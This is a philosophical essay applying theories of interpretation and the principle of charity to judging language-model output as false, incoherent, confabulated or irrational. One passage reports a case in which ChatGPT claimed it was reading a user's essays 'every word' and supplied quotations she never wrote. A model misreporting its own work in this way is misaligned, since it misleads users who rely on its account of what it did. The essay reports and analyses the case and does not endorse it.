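# Calling an AI System Incoherent: Charity, Standards and Mutual Understanding

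## How an interpreter finds meaning and belief in what is said

In the philosophy of language, interpretation means assigning meanings to a speaker's words and, along with them, beliefs and desires to the speaker. Much of the theory comes from W. V. O. Quine, his student Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett, four American philosophers of the later twentieth century. Its best-known rule, the principle of charity, is to read a speaker as mostly consistent and mostly right, other things equal.

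These philosophers wrote chiefly about people, but their work also bears on artificial intelligence. Users, journalists and researchers now call the output of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, irrational, incoherent or confabulated. Anyone who makes such a judgment has already decided what the output means, and often what the system believes or wants.

### Two unknowns

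A woman looks out of a window and says "It's pouring." A listener who knows English and takes her to be sincere can work out that she believes it is raining hard. If the listener knew what she believed but had no English, he could work out what the sentence means. A listener with neither piece of knowledge can do neither, because her choice of sentence depends on both what it means and what she believes. Davidson described a speaker's holding a sentence true as a "vector of two forces", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains as the joint product of what the words mean and what the speaker believes. In *Belief and the Basis of Meaning*, Davidson (1974) concluded that a theory of interpretation has to supply meanings and beliefs simultaneously, since an interpreter who starts with neither cannot have detailed knowledge of the speaker's beliefs.

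People who share a language rarely notice this circle. To show it, Quine and Davidson imagined an interpreter who shares nothing with the speaker except their surroundings.

### Quine's rabbit

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine describes a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and a man says "Gavagai." The linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit", because that is what she would have said. Then she tests the guess. In the account given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, she has already identified the local words for yes and no, so she can point at another rabbit and ask "Gavagai?" The man assents. She asks again when an owl is in view, and he dissents. If the same sensory stimulation prompts his assent to "Gavagai" and hers to "Lo, a rabbit", the two sentences have what Quine calls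 the same stimulus meaning.

That still leaves the meaning of "gavagai" open. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, so the man's yes fits all of these translations equally well. Asking him whether this gavagai is the same as that one does not help, because the linguist must first translate "is the same as", and she could equally well translate it as "is part of the same animal as". Quine held that only the man's behaviour can make a translation correct, and that where his behaviour fits several translations, there is no fact about which one is correct, rather than a fact that is hard to find.

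Logic gives the linguist a firmer check on her translations. Suppose the man assents to a sentence that she has translated as "the rabbit is on the grass and the rabbit is not on the grass". Quine advises her to suspect the translation. Labinaz's *Rationality in Linguistic Interpretation* quotes him as saying that an "interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation". The qualification "beyond a certain point" allows for a speaker who really is being silly, but Quine never specified where that point lies.

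### Davidson's method

Davidson called his own version radical interpretation. His interpreter builds a theory that gives the conditions under which each of the speaker's sentences is true, rather than pairing foreign sentences with English ones. She ties those conditions to objects and events in the world, whereas Quine had tied them to stimulation of the senses.

The interpreter begins by noting which sentences the speaker holds true, and when. She can do this early because, as Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas point out in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, one can tell that a person holds a sentence true without knowing which truth he takes it to express. For example, she records that the speaker holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Tuesday, and that it is raining near him at the time.

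Next she assumes that he believes what she would believe in his place. If she were standing in that rain, she would believe that it was raining, so she supposes that he does too. Having assumed what he believes, she can infer what his words mean, namely that "Es regnet", spoken by him at a given time, is true if and only if it is raining near him at that time.

The interpreter then has to revise her theory, because a single result of this kind proves very little. For example, the claim that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green is itself true, because both halves are true, but it is useless as an interpretation. She can rule it out because the speaker also uses "Schnee" in other sentences, which he utters in front of snow and never in front of lawns. The evidence therefore tests her whole theory of his language at once, and when a case doesn't fit, she may have to change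 a meaning or a belief she has attributed to him, or both.

The interpreter uses two principles of charity in this procedure. Under the principle of coherence, she assumes that the speaker reasons by the laws of logic, and she uses that assumption to find the structure of his language. If he accepts a compound sentence but rejects one of its parts, she has reason not to translate the connecting word as "and". Under the principle of correspondence, she assumes that he believes what she would believe in his position. This assumption applies most strictly to remarks about what is in front of them both, because there are more ways for him to be reasonably wrong about things further from the immediate scene.

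Either assumption can hold without the other. A speaker may have consistent beliefs that are largely mistaken, or be right about most things while contradicting himself about a few. In *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, Jackman (2003) makes the fair complaint that Davidson conflates the demand for truth with the demand for rationality.

Even with both assumptions in place, an interpreter sometimes cannot settle what a speaker means. Davidson imagined a speaker who calls emeralds blue. She may mean green by "blue" and be right about emeralds, or mean blue and be wrong about them. Davidson held that no fact settles which reading is correct, and that an interpreter may adopt either one if he uses it consistently. He thought this no more alarming than having two scales for temperature. But the speaker is mistaken only on the second reading. Davidson also thought that neighbours interpret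 each other just as strangers do, so the problem can arise even between people who share a vocabulary.

### Wilson's Caesar

The name "principle of charity" comes from the philosopher Neil Wilson, who proposed it in 1959 for the narrower purpose of finding out whom a speaker means by a proper name. Wilson imagined a man called Charles who says five things about "Caesar": that he conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to the ablative absolute (a Latin construction), and was married to Boadicea. Wilson's rule is to choose the person who makes the most of these statements true. Julius Caesar makes four of them true, while Prasutagus, the British king who was Boadicea's husband, makes only one true. So Charles is talking about Julius Caesar and is wrong about his marriage.

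The false statement about Boadicea counts as a mistake about Caesar only because an interpreter can use the other four statements to work out whom Charles means by "Caesar". If Charles had said nothing else, the same sentence might have been a true statement about Prasutagus, with "Caesar" as an odd name for him.

Jackman shows that counting statements is a crude method. Someone committed to "John has exactly three dogs" is also committed to his having more than one dog, more than two, fewer than four and so on without end, so there is no total to maximise. Jackman instead weighs commitments. One commitment outweighs another if the speaker would keep the first and give up the second on learning that one of them may be false. By this measure, Charles could mean Prasutagus after all, if he would give up his claims about Gaul, the Rubicon and the rest before his claim about the marriage.

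Critics object that a rule of this sort would have us interpret ordinary mistakes as true statements. Suppose a pedestrian feels drips from an air conditioner and says "It is raining." Under charity, it seems we should take her word "rain" to cover such drips, which would make her right. Jackman replies that the rule applies to all of a speaker's commitments together, and the pedestrian presumably also believes that rain falls from clouds. This reply works for her because she has said and done much else, so it would be much weaker for a speaker known from only a few sentences.

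### What each theory lets an interpreter call an error

Richard Grandy thought that charity was wrong to aim at making speakers' statements true. Under his principle of humanity (1973), the interpreter attributes the beliefs and desires that she would have herself in the speaker's circumstances, errors included. Suppose a villager who has watched the sun cross the sky all his life, and has never met an astronomer, says that the sun goes round the earth. An interpreter who had to make his statement true would need to find some strange meaning in his words. Grandy's interpreter takes them at face value and attributes to him a false belief that anyone in his place would hold, which is an error about the world rather than a failure of reason. Davidson's more careful formulations come close to this, since they allow the interpreter to attribute a false belief whenever what she knows of the speaker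 makes that more reasonable.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asked a different question. He supposed that an ideal knower has every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. The answer runs through six constraints, the first of which is charity in a form close to Grandy's. There must be some method of learning from evidence, I, and some set of basic values, V, that Karl and his interpreters share, such that approximately:

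I(our evidence) = our beliefs, and I(Karl's evidence) = Karl's beliefs

V(our beliefs) = our desires, and V(Karl's beliefs) = Karl's desires

The qualifier "approximately" is needed because Karl's upbringing may have altered both the method and the values. For example, he may never have learned to distrust hasty generalisations, and he may like raw eel.

Lewis's second constraint, rationalisation, requires that the beliefs and desires ascribed to Karl give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, each action has the highest expected utility given those beliefs and desires. The other constraints concern language. The interpretation should represent Karl and the people he talks to as trying to speak truly, and a finite and fairly simple set of rules should generate the meanings of his sentences. His beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say, and they should be the same whether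 stated in his language or in ours. Lewis thought Davidson relied too heavily on speech. He preferred to settle Karl's beliefs and desires first, from all of his behaviour and evidence, and then the meanings of his words. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) later admitted that he had framed the problem too individualistically, by asking about Karl without considering others of his kind.

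On this account, a false belief of Karl's is an innocent error if the shared method would have produced it from his evidence. A belief that no such method could have produced counts against either Karl or the interpretation. Lewis accepted that sometimes no assignment fits every constraint, and gave the confused desires of a compulsive thief as one example. In such cases an interpreter can only choose among compromises.

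Dennett held that treating something as a believer is useful for predicting what it will do. An interpreter can predict the behaviour of a pot on a stove from physics (the physical stance) and that of an alarm clock from what its maker built it to do (the design stance). Neither is practical for a person or a strong chess computer, so she assumes that it is a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly (the intentional stance). Interpretationism is the broader view that a system, human or not, has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them predicts its actions well enough. On this view, error first appears as a failed prediction. The interpreter can then change the beliefs and desires she attributed, or return to the design stance and look for a fault. When two attributions predict equally well, Dennett thought that no further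 fact would favour one of them.

An interpreter's approach to the speaker with the blue emeralds depends on the theory. Grandy's interpreter would ask what light she saw the stones in. Lewis's would look at how she learned her colour words and at which stones she picks when she wants one to match a green dress. Dennett's would accept whichever reading predicts her next choice, and would treat the two readings as equally good if both do.

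### A condition, and an objection

Charity in the everyday sense is a courtesy. Lander University's *The Principle of Charity in Philosophy*, a guide for students, describes it as temporarily setting aside one's own opinions to understand a view in its most credible form before criticising it. A reader can understand a text without doing this, but Davidson thought an interpreter could not do without his version of charity. Someone might say that rabbits are flat and white, that they come in packets of five hundred, and that he writes letters on them. The more he says of this kind, the more reason we have to think that "rabbit" is his word for paper, rather than that he has bizarre beliefs about rabbits. A belief is about rabbits partly because the person who holds it has many other beliefs that are true of rabbits. Without those, he can't be mistaken about rabbits, because his belief isn't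 about them. Davidson therefore claimed that if we can find no consistency at all in what someone says and does, he has given us nothing to interpret.

Labinaz distinguishes presuming that a speaker is sometimes, usually or always rational, and finds Davidson closest to the last, though Davidson allows for local lapses. Davidson ruled out only "great or obvious deviations from rationality", without saying how great or how obvious. Labinaz takes this vagueness as a reason to abandon the principle altogether. That seems hasty, because the example of the paper rabbits works without an exact threshold. But because of the vagueness, an interpreter cannot tell from charity alone whether a particular contradiction is a lapse by the speaker or a sign of mistranslation.

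Colin McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, rejects the condition itself by reducing Davidson's view to absurdity. He argues that if nobody could have beliefs unless most of them were true, the old sceptical worry that we might be wrong about the external world or other minds could never arise. It plainly does arise, so he concludes that ascribing beliefs cannot depend on charity. McGinn proposes that the interpreter should first work out what the speaker perceives, then assign beliefs and meanings.

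The argument will not persuade everyone, because Davidson held that interpretation does guarantee that much of what speakers say about the world is true, and a philosopher who agrees can also accept McGinn's conclusion about scepticism. McGinn's alternative method is more useful than the argument. An interpreter of a human being or an animal can start from the eyes and ears, before assuming anything about whether its beliefs are true, but it is far from clear what would play that role for a system that takes in only text.

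### How a language model produces text

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers first train it on an enormous amount of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the training program adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After enough training, the model can continue almost any passage plausibly. It also learns to continue text by people who were mistaken, lying or writing fiction, because the training text includes their work.

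Developers then train this general text-continuing model to answer questions, using example conversations, ratings of its answers, and tasks such as mathematics and programming where software can check the result. The assistant users meet, including its manners and its habit of saying "I", is largely a product of this stage.

The software around the model usually produces an answer by drawing one token at random according to the probabilities, adding it to the text, and running the model again on the longer text. Because of this sampling, the same question can get different answers. An unlucky early token can also make the rest of an answer worse, since everything later builds on it. At any moment, the model can take into account only the text in its context window, which contains the developer's instructions (often hidden from the user), the conversation so far, and any documents or search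 results the software has put there. Many recent models also generate written reasoning before the answer. That reasoning enters the context and affects what follows, but it is output from the same process, and researchers have to test whether it accurately describes the computation behind the answer.

Each of Davidson's steps is harder to carry out on such a system. His interpreter starts from sentences that the speaker holds true. A single sampled sentence is poor evidence of that, so she would want to know how often the model produces it and after what instructions. (Davidson himself discussed whether a machine can hold anything true.) Lewis's interpreter needs the speaker's history of evidence, which here consists of the vast training text that hardly anyone outside the company has seen and the few pages in the context window.

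### False, incoherent, confabulated, irrational

Suppose someone asks a model when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and it answers 1930. The bridge opened in 1932, so the answer is false. This verdict needs the least interpretation of the four because it only compares one statement with the facts. It still needs some, as the example of Charles and Caesar shows, because the critic has to identify which bridge the answer is about.

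Suppose the same answer goes on to say that cars crossed the bridge on the day it opened, and that no car crossed it before 1932. The answer now contradicts itself, so it is incoherent by the standard of logical consistency. A critic who asks the question twenty times and gets several different dates may also call the model incoherent, but by the standard of agreement between repeated attempts. A model can fail either standard while meeting the other, so the word "incoherent" means little until the critic names the standard. Coherence also doesn't guarantee truth, since a model that gives the wrong date of 1930 every time, with a matching story, is coherent by both standards.

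The user then asks where the date came from, and the model replies that it consulted the city archive. If the software gave it no means of consulting anything, the reply is a confabulation, meaning an account of oneself or of the facts that seems sincere but was produced without access to what it describes. Whether a statement is a confabulation depends on how it was produced, so a confabulation can be true by luck, and a false statement may instead come from faithfully reading a bad source.

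A critic who calls the answer irrational has to say what evidence the system had and what it was trying to do. If the context window contained a reliable history of the bridge with the date 1932, and the task was to report the date correctly, then 1930 is a poor response to the evidence. If the date was misprinted as 1930 in the history, the answer is false but reasonable, like the villager's belief about the sun. If the system had hidden instructions to write a quiz with one deliberate mistake, 1930 may be the right output.

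## Whether a language model is a speaker, and which speaker it is

A critic who calls 1930 the wrong date for the Sydney Harbour Bridge assumes that the model's words are about the bridge. Calling the model irrational also assumes that something believes what the words state. Quine and Davidson had little need to separate these assumptions, because their interpreter always has a speaker in front of her. With a language model, the first assumption could be true and the second false. Some philosophers deny that the output means anything, while others hold that it has its ordinary meaning even if nobody means anything by it. Those who think there is a believer still have to say whether it is the trained network, a single conversation, or the character the user seems to be talking to.

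### Sita's bat

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models have no such intentions. In their best example of the role of intentions, a woman called Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so her listeners take her to mean the baseball bat, which would make her statement true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If that judgment is correct, "bat" meant the animal she had in mind, although her listeners had no reason to interpret her that way. An interpreter who simply made her statement true would misunderstand her, whereas Grandy's interpreter, who asks what the interpreter would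 have believed in Sita's place, could understand her correctly.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point from ambiguous words to all words. A string of letters has no meaning of its own, and different communities use the same string differently. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Toronto and may be about a car in London, so a speaker has to attach her words to one set of conventions. She need not do this consciously. If she says "bat", it is enough that her concept of the animal, rather than her concept of the sports equipment, leads her to say it.

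They find nothing comparable in a language model. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers that the F train stops near the university, and she wants to pass that on. A model only calculates likely tokens, which often aren't whole words, because the software splits text according to how often letters occur together. Sita could phrase her directions in several ways and still express the same belief, but the software chooses at random among likely tokens, and different choices can lead to answers that disagree.

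One part of this argument holds only for the first step of the model's computation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye claim that the letters of "bat" get the same vector (the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network) whether they refer to the animal or the equipment, so nothing in the model could settle which is meant. But Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the network revises each vector at every layer based on the surrounding tokens. By the later layers, "bat" in a sentence about caves can have quite a different vector from "bat" in a sentence about baseball. The model can therefore have an internal state that distinguishes the two uses, though Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still reply that a difference between vectors is not an intention, and that vectors too are open to many interpretations.

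### Meaning without a mind

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, present the dispute as three claims that cannot all be true: chatbot output is meaningful, output is meaningful only if communicative intentions lie behind it, and chatbots have no communicative intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who regard ChatGPT as a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires, reject the third. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, though they think chatbots probably do lack communicative intentions.

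Their evidence comes from people. A doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" for his child but sends it to a nurse by mistake. The nurse tests a patient at four and can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions, even though he had no such test in mind. Slips of the tongue suggest the same thing. The mental process that selects words runs automatically and sometimes picks a related word, so a speaker who wants the word "racket" may say "tennis bat", and "bat" still counts as what she said.

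These cases show that words can mean something other than what the speaker intends, but the doctor and the tennis player both meant something, so the cases do not show that words can have meaning with no intention behind them. Stone and Stojnić therefore need a positive account of where meaning comes from, and they find it in the history of words. "Racket" the sports equipment goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while "racket" the noise began as an English imitation of a sound. Which word a speaker has used depends on which stored item her language system selected and on the chain of earlier uses from which she acquired it. A network trained on human text gets its words through the same chains, unlike marks that the wind leaves in sand, and Stone and Stojnić argue that its training separates the two uses of "racket".

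This modest conclusion is enough for much of what critics want to do. They can check the output against the facts, and its sentences against each other, without deciding whether the model has a mind. Stone and Stojnić explicitly leave aside whether Claude means that Madrid is the capital of Spain when it outputs that sentence. So a text can contradict itself even if there is no incoherent thinker. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the text doesn't contradict itself either, because meaningless strings can't contradict each other, and the conflict is between meanings that a reader has supplied.

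### Marion Starlight

Perhaps a language model's output gets its meaning from the people who wrote the training text. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use "bibliotechnism" for the view that language models, like libraries and printing presses, pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a photocopier and sets it off, the copy is still about Shakespeare because the original was.

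Language models also produce sentences that nobody has written before, so bibliotechnism needs more than copying to explain why their output is meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a simple program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name chosen at random. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is false but meaningful, because its words come from meaningful originals and the program reliably preserves their grammar. They suggest that a language model has to carry over intelligibility from its training text, meaning that someone could understand the sentences it produces by the conventions of the language. A model trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text, but would produce gibberish if it had been trained on gibberish.

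Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model responds only to statistics. If a community's language looked exactly like English on the page but meant something quite different, a network trained on its writings would end up with the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. This is true, but a process can preserve meaning without being able to detect it. A photocopier would also make identical copies of the two communities' books, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies inherit the meaning of their originals.

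Lederman and Mahowald themselves raise a harder problem for bibliotechnism. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a new name for that person, and state some facts about them. The output described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. A reader can work out that this is Robespierre, much as Wilson's interpreter works out whom Charles means by "Caesar". But if the name is new, nobody in the training text had used it for Robespierre, so it can't get its reference from earlier use. The problem is clearer when a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters and then names its parts, which did not exist until the model produced them.

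A human intention might still make the names in a model's output refer. The maker of a thermometer intends each reading to stand for a temperature, including temperatures nobody has thought about, and the makers of a chatbot may have an equally general intention. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends a view like this, in which names in the output have no link to human chains of reference but the output can still be true or false. Lederman and Mahowald reply that two teams might build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if names referred only in the chatbot's output. Appealing to the user's intention has a similar problem, since a randomly generated prompt could happen to contain the same request and lead to the same text.

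They find the reader's intention the most promising source, but relying on it would include too many cases. If a frog evolved to croak something like "rain" on the nights before wet days, English speakers could learn about the weather from it, but the frog would not have used an English word. The problem would disappear if the model had its own beliefs and intentions, because "Marion Starlight" would then refer to Robespierre just as any newly invented name refers to its bearer. That is a reason to take such states seriously, though someone who already doubts that the output has meaning can deny that the name refers to anything.

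### Charity that the text has not earned

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, accepts the usual arguments that chatbot output is literally meaningless, but denies that people who converse with chatbots must be confused. An actor can stab Caesar with a banana if the audience imagines it is a dagger, whatever the farmer who grew it intended. Mallory argues that users likewise treat the chatbot's text as a prop in a game of make-believe, in which the chatbot is a character who speaks. Users can learn facts from this game, just as someone told that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot can find it on a map by imagining a boot.

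Hattiangadi and Schoubye likewise think readers give the output an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and the output is that a bat is a mammal and can fly. The reader takes "bat" to mean the animal because the answer is relevant and true only on that reading. She assumes that the producer is rational and cooperative. This is charity, but unlike Davidson's interpreter, she does not test it against a speaker's behaviour.

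The worry that people are too generous to machines goes back to ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to parody a psychotherapist. It used simple rules to turn the user's statements into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He concluded that such programs could cause delusional thinking in normal people. Mallory thinks it more plausible that the secretary imagined a listener while knowing there was none. Her request is consistent with both explanations, since people also want privacy when they write a diary.

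Imagination is a less convincing explanation when the user acts on what the output states. Stone and Stojnić discuss a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg wanted ChatGPT's help choosing essays to send to a literary agent. She supplied links to the essays, and the output praised her work. When she asked whether ChatGPT was really reading them, it produced "I am actually reading them—every word", along with supposed quotations. Guinzburg had written none of the quoted lines, and ChatGPT had not retrieved the essays.

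The case is instructive because the replies were so coherent. As Stone and Stojnić point out, they answered Guinzburg's questions, gave causes and contrasts, and qualified or withdrew earlier statements when she objected. An interpreter normally takes such behaviour as evidence of a rational speaker who is keeping track of the facts. A model can learn the pattern from human conversations without having read what is being discussed, so its fluency is much weaker evidence than a person's would be. Readers still have reason to interpret the text, since Guinzburg caught the error by charitably taking the words in their ordinary sense, then comparing them with her essays instead of continuing to assume they were true.

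### Predicting what it will output

Interpretationists think that successful prediction can also justify charity about belief. Lederman and Mahowald say that attributing beliefs and desires must give fairly accurate predictions in a wide range of circumstances that one can specify in advance, and that the predictions must be easy to derive. "The apple wants to reach the ground" fails because we have no independent way to tell when the apple will want this. Attributing beliefs to ELIZA fails too, because a description of its rules predicts its mistakes better than any beliefs would. A description of a modern language model as a next-word predictor may be accurate, but nobody can use it to work out how the model will respond to a problem about trains. It is much easier to predict the response by treating the model as a system that knows some arithmetic and wants to solve the problem, and this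 usually works.

Belief in this sense requires neither consciousness nor perfect consistency. People shiver, make slips of the tongue and remember things that never happened, and we explain these lapses by biology without concluding that people have no beliefs. We can similarly explain a model's lapses by its training, as long as its beliefs still explain enough of the rest of its behavior.

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, tested the approach with questions about the novelist Honoré de Balzac. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, produced the statement that Balzac had married Ewelina Hańska in Berdychiv, Ukraine. Frankish then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and where a reader called Sally should go to visit the town where Balzac, her favourite author, had married. The replies were all consistent with one another. Frankish thinks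 one could have predicted their general drift only by attributing to the model the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv.

Frankish attributes millions of beliefs to a language model but only one desire, which is to play what he calls the chat game. Dennett's strategy attributes to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and a language model has no needs that it could meet by informing or comforting anyone. In the chat game, the player produces replies that are cooperative by human standards, and the user can change the rules by asking for fiction or verse. On this view, the model never asserts, advises or apologises, and an irrational output is only a bad move in the game as the user has set it up.

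Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but inconclusive evidence that they have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires also require. In one experiment on representation, Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a second program to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the network's internal activity, and its error rate was 1.7 per cent. On dispositions, Goldstein and Levinstein think the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They look for representations mainly in the network and for dispositions mainly in the chatbot built on it, so a belief, which requires both, is hard to assign to either alone.

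The dispositions are easier to find when software gives the model a memory and something to do. *AI Wellbeing (2025)* discusses "language agents" built by Park and colleagues, characters that record what they observe and consult their goals when deciding what deserves attention. One started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the party took shape over the day through many conversations. Little besides that goal connects the conversations. The goal belongs to the whole agent, including its stored memories, because the network alone would have no record of whom it had invited.

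### Davidson's triangle

Davidson asked for more than predictable conversation. Alan Turing had proposed judging whether a machine thinks by whether a questioner, exchanging only typed messages with it, can tell it from a person. In "Turing's Test" (1990), Davidson objected that typed messages hide how the words connect with things, which is what an interpreter most needs to see. A questioner who reads "It's pouring" on a screen cannot tell whether the machine produces that sentence when it rains. Davidson thought that for the machine's words to mean anything, it would need a history of dealings with the world, and the questioner would need to see some of those dealings.

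Davidson's triangulation argument explains why a second person also matters. Suppose a child says "table" whenever there is a table in front of her. The table reflects light into her eyes, and her nerves carry signals to her brain. All of these cause her to say the word, and nothing about the child alone settles which of them the word is about. But her mother also responds to the table, and to what the child says. The two chains of causes meet at the table, so the word is about the table. Her mother also helps her discover that she can be wrong, for instance by correcting her when she calls a bench a table. Davidson held that a creature without any idea of error has no beliefs.

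A chatbot that exchanges only text with its user seems to lack one corner of this triangle. The two respond to each other, but only the user can see the table. Some philosophers think that the training text makes up for this. Hattiangadi and Schoubye recount an example, adapted from Mandelkern and Linzen, about Lucy, who learns the name "Peano" from an unreliable website and then tells her teacher that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so she is wrong, but she is still talking about Peano because she got his name from people who used it for him. A model might refer to Peano in the same way. However, Lucy can also point at tables and complain about the rain, so she adds the borrowed name to a vocabulary already connected to the world, whereas a text-only model would have to borrow all its words.

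Systems that use tools come closer to triangulation. Suppose a programming agent changes a file, runs a test, receives an error message and changes the file again. A programmer has the same file open and objects that the agent has fixed the wrong function. Both respond to the file and to each other's responses, and either can correct the other. The agent receives only text about the file, but the child likewise receives only nerve signals from the table, and triangulation was supposed to explain how her word can still be about the table. I see no good reason to deny that the agent can triangulate for words such as "file", "test" and "error", though it does not follow that its words for rain or rabbits are connected to the world in the same way.

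It is less clear whether the agent has any idea of being wrong. It may revise the code because text of this kind usually continues with a revision. Davidson's standard here was high, and he denied that even dogs have beliefs, because they have no language. Still, an interpreter's main evidence that a human programmer understands his mistake is also that he changes his mind when the test fails. If the agent meets Davidson's conditions, it may do so only while the record of the task remains in its context window, so it matters exactly what occupies the machine's corner of the triangle.

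### Balzac's two weddings

In another of Frankish's trials, ChatGPT's output placed Balzac's wedding in Paris. Frankish varied his questions slightly between trials, but suppose two users ask the same question in separate conversations, and one gets Berdychiv while the other gets Paris and a denial that the wedding took place in Ukraine. Balzac and Hańska married once, so at least one answer is false. But if two dinner guests gave these answers, neither would have contradicted himself, because two contradictory statements make a believer incoherent only if that believer holds both.

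Frankish considers identifying the believer with the abstract model, such as GPT-4, but abstract things do not cause anything. He therefore works with a physical copy of the model running on a server, though he allows that there may be a case for choosing that copy's activity in one chat session instead. The physical copy is an awkward choice for judging coherence, because whether anything had contradicted itself could then depend on how busy the servers are. A company can run many copies of the same trained network, and server load may determine whether our two users reach one copy or two.

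If the subject is instead the trained network that all the copies share, both answers come from one subject, but it is not obvious that it believes both. If the network answered Berdychiv in ninety-seven of a hundred fresh conversations and Paris in three, an interpreter could attribute the belief in Berdychiv and treat Paris as a slip caused by random sampling. If the split were fifty-five to forty-five, neither belief would predict the next answer well, and the interpreter would do better to attribute no settled belief. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists coherence among the conditions for counting an internal state as a belief, along with accuracy, use in producing output, and presence across different domains. By such a standard, a network whose answers are too inconsistent has no beliefs on the matter, and so no inconsistent ones. The charge of incoherence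 would be strongest if the network answered Berdychiv whenever the question was about Balzac's life and Paris whenever it was about Hańska's. Each answer would then be stable and would guide further answers, but the two could not both be true.

If each conversation is a separate subject, the two users have spoken to different subjects, one of which is mistaken. A subject would be incoherent only if it answered both Berdychiv and Paris in the same conversation without retracting the first answer. Coherence is easier to achieve on this view because the earlier answers are still in the context window. In Frankish's transcript, the later replies about the bride and about Sally could build on the earlier mention of Berdychiv. A product that carries notes from one conversation to the next would make the boundary between subjects less clear, since the second answer might then draw on a record of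 the first.

The remaining candidate is the persona, the character that the model presents. Mallory notes that ELIZA was the program and DOCTOR the character it played. Our two users would probably both say that they had talked to ChatGPT, the helpful assistant, and so would think that one character had contradicted itself. But a character's inconsistency can be the author's fault. Dr Watson's war wound is in his shoulder in one Sherlock Holmes story and in his leg in another, and readers blame Conan Doyle. If the second user had first asked for a boastful Parisian tour guide, the two answers would belong to different characters, and neither would have contradicted itself. The character can also change halfway through a conversation.

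Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, in "Role play with large language models" (2023), give a reason to doubt that the character has settled beliefs. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and answer yes-or-no questions until the user gives up. The chatbot then names an object that fits its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. A person who did this would be cheating, because she was supposed to choose one object at the start, but the chatbot may never have chosen one. Shanahan and his colleagues argue that the model maintains a range of characters compatible with the text so far, and that each new sentence narrows the range. So there may have been no fact about which city the assistant believed in before our users asked about the wedding.

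The choice of subject also affects what counts as correcting the contradiction. Suppose the second user pastes the first user's transcript into her own conversation, and the model's next output retracts Paris and gives Berdychiv instead. Her conversation now contains a correction, and the assistant appears to respond to evidence. But the trained network has not changed, and the next person to ask may still get Paris.

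## Why behaviour alone cannot separate unusual goals from faulty reasoning

Suppose an office uses a program to order its supplies. The program buys a pack of paper for £6 when another shop sells the same paper for £4. When it can buy the same pens for £3 or £5, it buys the £3 ones. Most people would say the program is trying to save money and makes a mistake about paper, but it could also be reasoning well towards a goal nobody expected. An observer might hope to find out which by watching it for longer.

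In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour alone cannot show whether an agent has unusual goals or faulty reasoning, even if the observer knows everything the agent would ever do. The paper concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes a person's actions and tries to infer what the person wants, usually on the assumption that the person acts rationally apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption because people also make systematic mistakes. Their formal definitions don't require the agent to be human, so the result also applies to a person judging a machine.

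### Splitting behaviour into goals and reasoning

A policy, π, specifies the action an agent takes in each situation it could meet. For a language model, a situation could be the whole text in the context window, and an action could be the next token. A reward function, R, assigns each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1, with higher numbers for what the agent wants more. A planner, p, takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the agent's reasoning, good and bad. One planner might return the policy that earns the most reward over a lifetime, while another might ignore any reward after a certain date.

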